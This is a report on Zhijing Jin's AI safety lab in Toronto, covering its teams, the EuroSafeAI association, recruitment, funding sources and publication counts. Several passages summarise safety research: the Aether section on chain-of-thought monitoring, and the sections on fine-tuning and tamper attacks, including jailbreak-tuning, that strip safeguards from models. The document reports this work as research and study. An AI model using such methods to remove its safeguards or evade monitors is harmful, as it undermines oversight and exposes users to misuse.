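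Jin's answer partly reflects the question the institute asked, but her emphasis also seems to have changed over time. The same profile still includes the summary of her 2022 fellowship, which is about NLP for social good and the link between NLP and causality. The newer statement cites papers from 2025.

Jin lists largely the same research for the institute as elsewhere, but categorizes some of it differently. The lab cites *Democratic or Authoritarian?* on its site to support the case for democratic resilience, while Jin lists it for the institute as an example of work on existential safety. Jin also lists the Causal AI Scientist as existential safety work, having presented it to CIFAR as a route to scientific breakthroughs. GovSim appears under the heading of aligning AI through moral reasoning.

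Corr2Cause and GovSim have some bearing on the risk Jin describes, because misaligned agents would be more dangerous if they could not foresee the effects of their actions on people, or if they undermined cooperation. The connection is less clear for the Causal AI Scientist. A system that does research autonomously could help people study AI safety, but it could also speed up the development of the powerful AI that worries her, and Jin does not explain in the statement why she expects the benefit to be greater.

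## Teams, recruitment, collaborators and money

The Jinesis AI Lab has three teams, according to Jin's homepage. One works at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. A European team works with MPI-IS, ETH Zürich and EuroSafeAI, a nonprofit that Jin founded. The third, the "Global team", is made up of international researchers interested in AI and social good.

In its early 2026 newsletter, the Jinesis AI Lab reported more than 50 active members from 18 countries, ranging from undergraduates to doctoral students, but did not give the size of each team. Jin listed about 20 members on her homepage in March 2026, seven of them doctoral students, and referred readers to her CV for the rest.

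In her thesis, Jin thanks people she had advised, including at least five who are on the homepage: David Guzman, Jiarui Liu, Yahang Qi, Samuel Simko and Sawal Acharya. About a quarter of the people on the homepage had therefore worked with her before she finished her doctorate. By March 2026, Liu and Qi were doctoral students, Guzman and Simko were research assistants, and Acharya was a master's student. Guzman, who publishes as David Guzman Piedrahita, led the study of free-riding among reasoning models.

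Jin also works in Tübingen herself, which links the European team to the place where she did her doctorate. She has a post with Schölkopf at MPI-IS and an entry as a research scientist at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, part of the ELLIS network. These may be the same job, because the only research scientist post she mentions in the entry is the one at Max Planck.

### EuroSafeAI

EuroSafeAI is a Swiss association (*Verein*) with its seat in the canton of Zürich. According to OnlineInfo.ch's *EuroSafeAI* (2026), which reproduces data from the Swiss commercial register, its purpose is to promote the safety and responsible development of AI for the good of society through research and the exchange of knowledge. It may not pursue profit, and its officers serve without pay.

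The board has three members. Xuanqiang Huang, the president, is almost certainly the master's student who goes by Angelo Huang on the lab's homepage. Pepijn Cobben, the master's student who led the GT-HarmBench study, is vice-president, and Jin is an ordinary member. Any two of them must sign together to commit the association, so the two students could do so without Jin. In practice she is plainly the senior figure, and EuroSafeAI's *Multi-Agent AI Safety for Democracy* describes the organisation as led by her.

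EuroSafeAI's exact launch date is unclear. OnlineInfo.ch's *Jin Zhijing* (2026) dates Jin's seat on its board to 2026, and she added EuroSafeAI to her homepage between January and March of that year. The association may be slightly older, since a Swiss association can exist before it enters the register.

According to Jinesis Lab's *EuroSafeAI Launch Event*, 72 people came to the launch in Zürich. The programme had 20 minutes on the mission and 40 minutes of short talks on AI risks, misuse and coordination, followed by drinks. Jin spoke alongside Huang, Cobben, Simko and Guzman.

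EuroSafeAI overlaps heavily with the lab. Its website is on a University of Toronto domain, and its *Our Research* page mostly lists papers from Jin's group. One of them, the GovSim paper, dates from 2024, before the association appeared on the register. Some of the summaries are out of date or wrong. EuroSafeAI lists 78,836 prompts from 47 countries for SocialHarmBench, far more than the lab lists on its own site.

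EuroSafeAI's *Join Our Mission* lists one vacancy, for a communications manager who would work on site in Toronto for 20 to 40 hours a week. The lab's newsletter advertises what looks like the same job.

EuroSafeAI therefore seems to be more a Swiss legal entity for people already in the lab than a second research group. Neither organisation explains why the European team needs a legal entity, but a registered nonprofit can accept grants and sign contracts in its own name, which an informal group of students at several institutions cannot do.

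### How people join and where they go

People who want to do research with the lab apply through forms on Jin's homepage, and EuroSafeAI also accepts general applications. Doctoral students at Toronto must also be admitted to the university. Some arrive with scholarships. Yongjin Yang received a Connaught International Scholarship, which Toronto gives to roughly 15 to 20 incoming international doctoral students a year across all subjects. Andrei Muresanu was one of two computer science students to receive a Vector Scholarship in AI.

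Research assistants can gain experience at the lab before starting a doctorate. The lab says its assistants have gone on to doctoral programmes at Toronto, ETH Zürich, Carnegie Mellon, Cambridge and elsewhere. It does not say how many applied or how many were accepted, so it is unclear how typical these outcomes are.

Some people stay in the group as they advance. Muresanu appears as a master's student in the newsletter and as a doctoral student on the homepage in March. Qi, whom Jin advised before the lab began, is now a doctoral student there and has a place in a training programme run by CANSSI Ontario, a statistics institute.

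Others join with an outside fellowship. In early 2026 the lab was mentoring three Cooperative AI Research Fellows, Van Quynh Thi Truong, Yves Bicker and Mariana Meireles, who were to work on safety in multi-agent systems. The fellowship as a whole had accepted 11 of more than 1,100 applicants, or about 1%.

Jin also helps run a year-round mentorship programme for the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional society in natural language processing. The programme has more than 650 mentees and 90 mentors. Jin presents it as community service, not as a way into her group.

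### Aether

Rohan Subramani, one of Jin's doctoral students, founded Aether, a research group that works on the safety of LLM agents. Subramani, Rauno Arike and Shubhorup Biswas were its three full-time researchers when it advertised for one or two more to start in early 2026. They work from Trajectory Labs, a Toronto venue where Yang and another member of Jin's lab, Punya Syon Pandey, have given talks.

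Aether's research so far has mostly been on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well a person or a second AI system can spot misbehaviour by reading a reasoning model's written steps. Subramani and Arike have studied how a monitor's performance changes with the information it has access to. The group was also considering work on keeping models safe when they continue to learn after training, and on filtering the text they train on.

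The lab lists Aether's founding in its own news, but Aether calls itself independent, and its structure supports this. Jin is one of five advisers, who also include Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and Erik Jenner of Google DeepMind. Aether does its own hiring and pays about US$100,000 a year on contracts that run to the end of 2026. It prefers candidates to work with the group part-time for one to three months before joining for longer. Aether describes Subramani as a full-time researcher, and it is unclear how this fits with a doctorate.

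### The main collaborators

The lab's newsletter features ten recent papers. Jin is an author of all ten, and seven also have at least one of her former supervisors (Schölkopf, Sachan and Mihalcea) as a co-author. *CORE*, a study of how LLM agents interact in game-like situations, is the only one written entirely by people listed on Jin's homepage. Some of the unlisted authors on the other nine may still be lab members.

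Mihalcea co-wrote five of the ten, all of them about politics or society. For one of these papers, the researchers collected 500 disputed historical events from 45 countries. They paired a factual account of each event with a revisionist one and tested models with 11 kinds of prompt per event. How far the models' answers supported the revisionist account depended on the country and the wording.

Another covers 24 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, with 1,152 scenarios in eight languages. The 11 models tested accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more often than on political and civil ones. Their answers also varied considerably between languages.

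Schölkopf is an author of both studies and of three others on the list. One of these, *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, also with Mihalcea, found that models generally lean towards democratic values but are more favourable to authoritarian leaders when prompted in Mandarin. Only one of his five papers, the work on DoVerifier, is mainly about causal reasoning, the subject on which he supervised Jin's doctorate. His work with her has clearly broadened, but the author lists do not show whether he designed the studies or mainly supervised the people who carried them out.

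Sachan's only paper on the list is also the DoVerifier study, and he still works with Jin on how models reason. Their joint project for the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences aims to distinguish reasoning from memorisation, the difficulty that arose with CLadder.

The AI safety research organisation FAR.AI works with the group on how models lose their safeguards. *Accidental Misalignment* (2025) studies fine-tuning on harmless data, which a company might do to adapt a model to its own field. Pandey, Simko, Jin and FAR.AI's Kellin Pelrine fine-tuned models on different datasets, attacked them, and looked for features of the data, such as wording and toxicity, that correlated with successful attacks. They found that even seemingly benign datasets can make a model more vulnerable. According to the lab, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites both this paper and GovSim.

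*TamperBench* (2026) compares how well 21 open-weight models withstand nine types of attack meant to remove their safeguards. The researchers tried many settings for each attack, because a model that withstands a badly tuned attack may not withstand a better one. They also measured whether the models remained useful afterwards. Jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model on prompts designed to get around its safeguards, was generally the most damaging.

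### The CA$8 million

The lab says it has received CA$8 million in research grants since 2025. It thanks ten major funders but does not say how much each gave. At least one of them, the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave Jin a doctoral fellowship before the lab existed.

CIFAR has published the clearest figure. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Jin's project on game-theoretic safety guarantees will receive $165,000 for one year, along with computing resources and expert support. That is about 2% of the lab's total, or 4% if CIFAR extends the grant for a second year. Jin wants to go beyond measurement to prove limits on misaligned behaviour when several agents work together, and to turn the results into tools for policymakers and developers.

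The grant is part of the Alignment Project, an international funding coalition led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The lab's newsletter thanks the Alignment Project and CIFAR's programme separately, so it is unclear whether the lab has one grant or two. Amii, the Edmonton institute whose researchers won two of CIFAR's other three awards, describes them as Alignment Project grants, so the lab may have thanked both partners for the same money.

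Two grants seem more likely than one, but neither funder has confirmed a second. In its newsletter, the lab connects its UK entry with OpenAI's alignment team and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and does not mention CIFAR there. The coalition is also much larger than CIFAR's four awards, with total funding of £27 million according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

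Jin also shares a 2026 Catalyst grant with Matt Ratto of the University of Toronto. CIFAR describes their subject as "sociologically naïve" AI, meaning systems that pick up correlations from text without understanding the norms and institutions behind them. Ratto and Jin plan to build causal reasoning modules that take social context into account.

CIFAR does not give the size of the grant. It lists eight Catalyst awards for 2026, and in March it announced more than $1 million for "sociotechnical challenges in AI safety". If the announcement refers to those eight awards, they average more than $125,000 each. The lab may have calculated its total before this grant arrived.

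The AI Safety Fund supports a University of Toronto project on how sanctions regulate groups of LLM agents. Jin almost certainly leads the project, though Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* does not name its leader. Her lab thanks the fund in its newsletter, she lists a project called SanctSim on her homepage, and in her group's study of free-riding, agents could punish one another.

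The Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, says that 11 grantees received a total of more than $5 million. An equal share would be about US$455,000, or roughly CA$600,000, though the projects probably received different amounts. The fund's money came from the four companies and from donors including Schmidt Sciences, which also supports Jin directly, so the ten funding sources named in the newsletter partly overlap.

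Schmidt Sciences does not state an amount for the project with Sachan. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* has a joint entry for the universities of Toronto and Michigan that includes Jin's lab, and the lab lists the fund as a supporter. The lab also has a Discovery Grant from NSERC, the Canadian government's funding agency for science and engineering.

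If the estimates for the Catalyst and AI Safety Fund grants are about right, those grants and the CIFAR award total less than CA$1 million, so most of the CA$8 million must have come from other grants. The CA$8 million is hard to compare with the lab's yearly costs because it may include money for several years ahead. The lab also does not say whether it counts a shared grant in full or only its own part.

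### What the paper counts show

The lab counts 60 peer-reviewed papers at top AI conferences and 39 preprints since its founding in December 2024. That is about four peer-reviewed papers a month, which is very high for a new professor's group but less surprising for a group with more than 50 members.

The newsletter's total of 99 papers and preprints in little more than a year is hard to reconcile with Jin's own publication record. In August 2026, her biography on the Acceleration Consortium's website credited her with more than 80 papers over her whole career. The biography may be out of date, or the lab may count papers that its members wrote without Jin.

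The lab does not explain how it calculates the total, so some work may also be counted more than once. The human rights study appeared at a workshop in 2025 and in the EACL conference proceedings in 2026. *Accidental Misalignment* had become *Accidental Vulnerability* by the time it appeared at a conference in 2026. A preprint can also later become a peer-reviewed paper, and the lab does not say in its newsletter whether it then removes the work from its count of preprints.

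Even an exact count would mostly measure how many projects the lab's members took part in. *NLP for Social Good*, a survey with many authors, including Jin and Mihalcea, counts as much as *CORE*, which four lab members wrote alone. Dividing credit for each paper among its authors would give a lower figure but a better estimate of the lab's share of the work.
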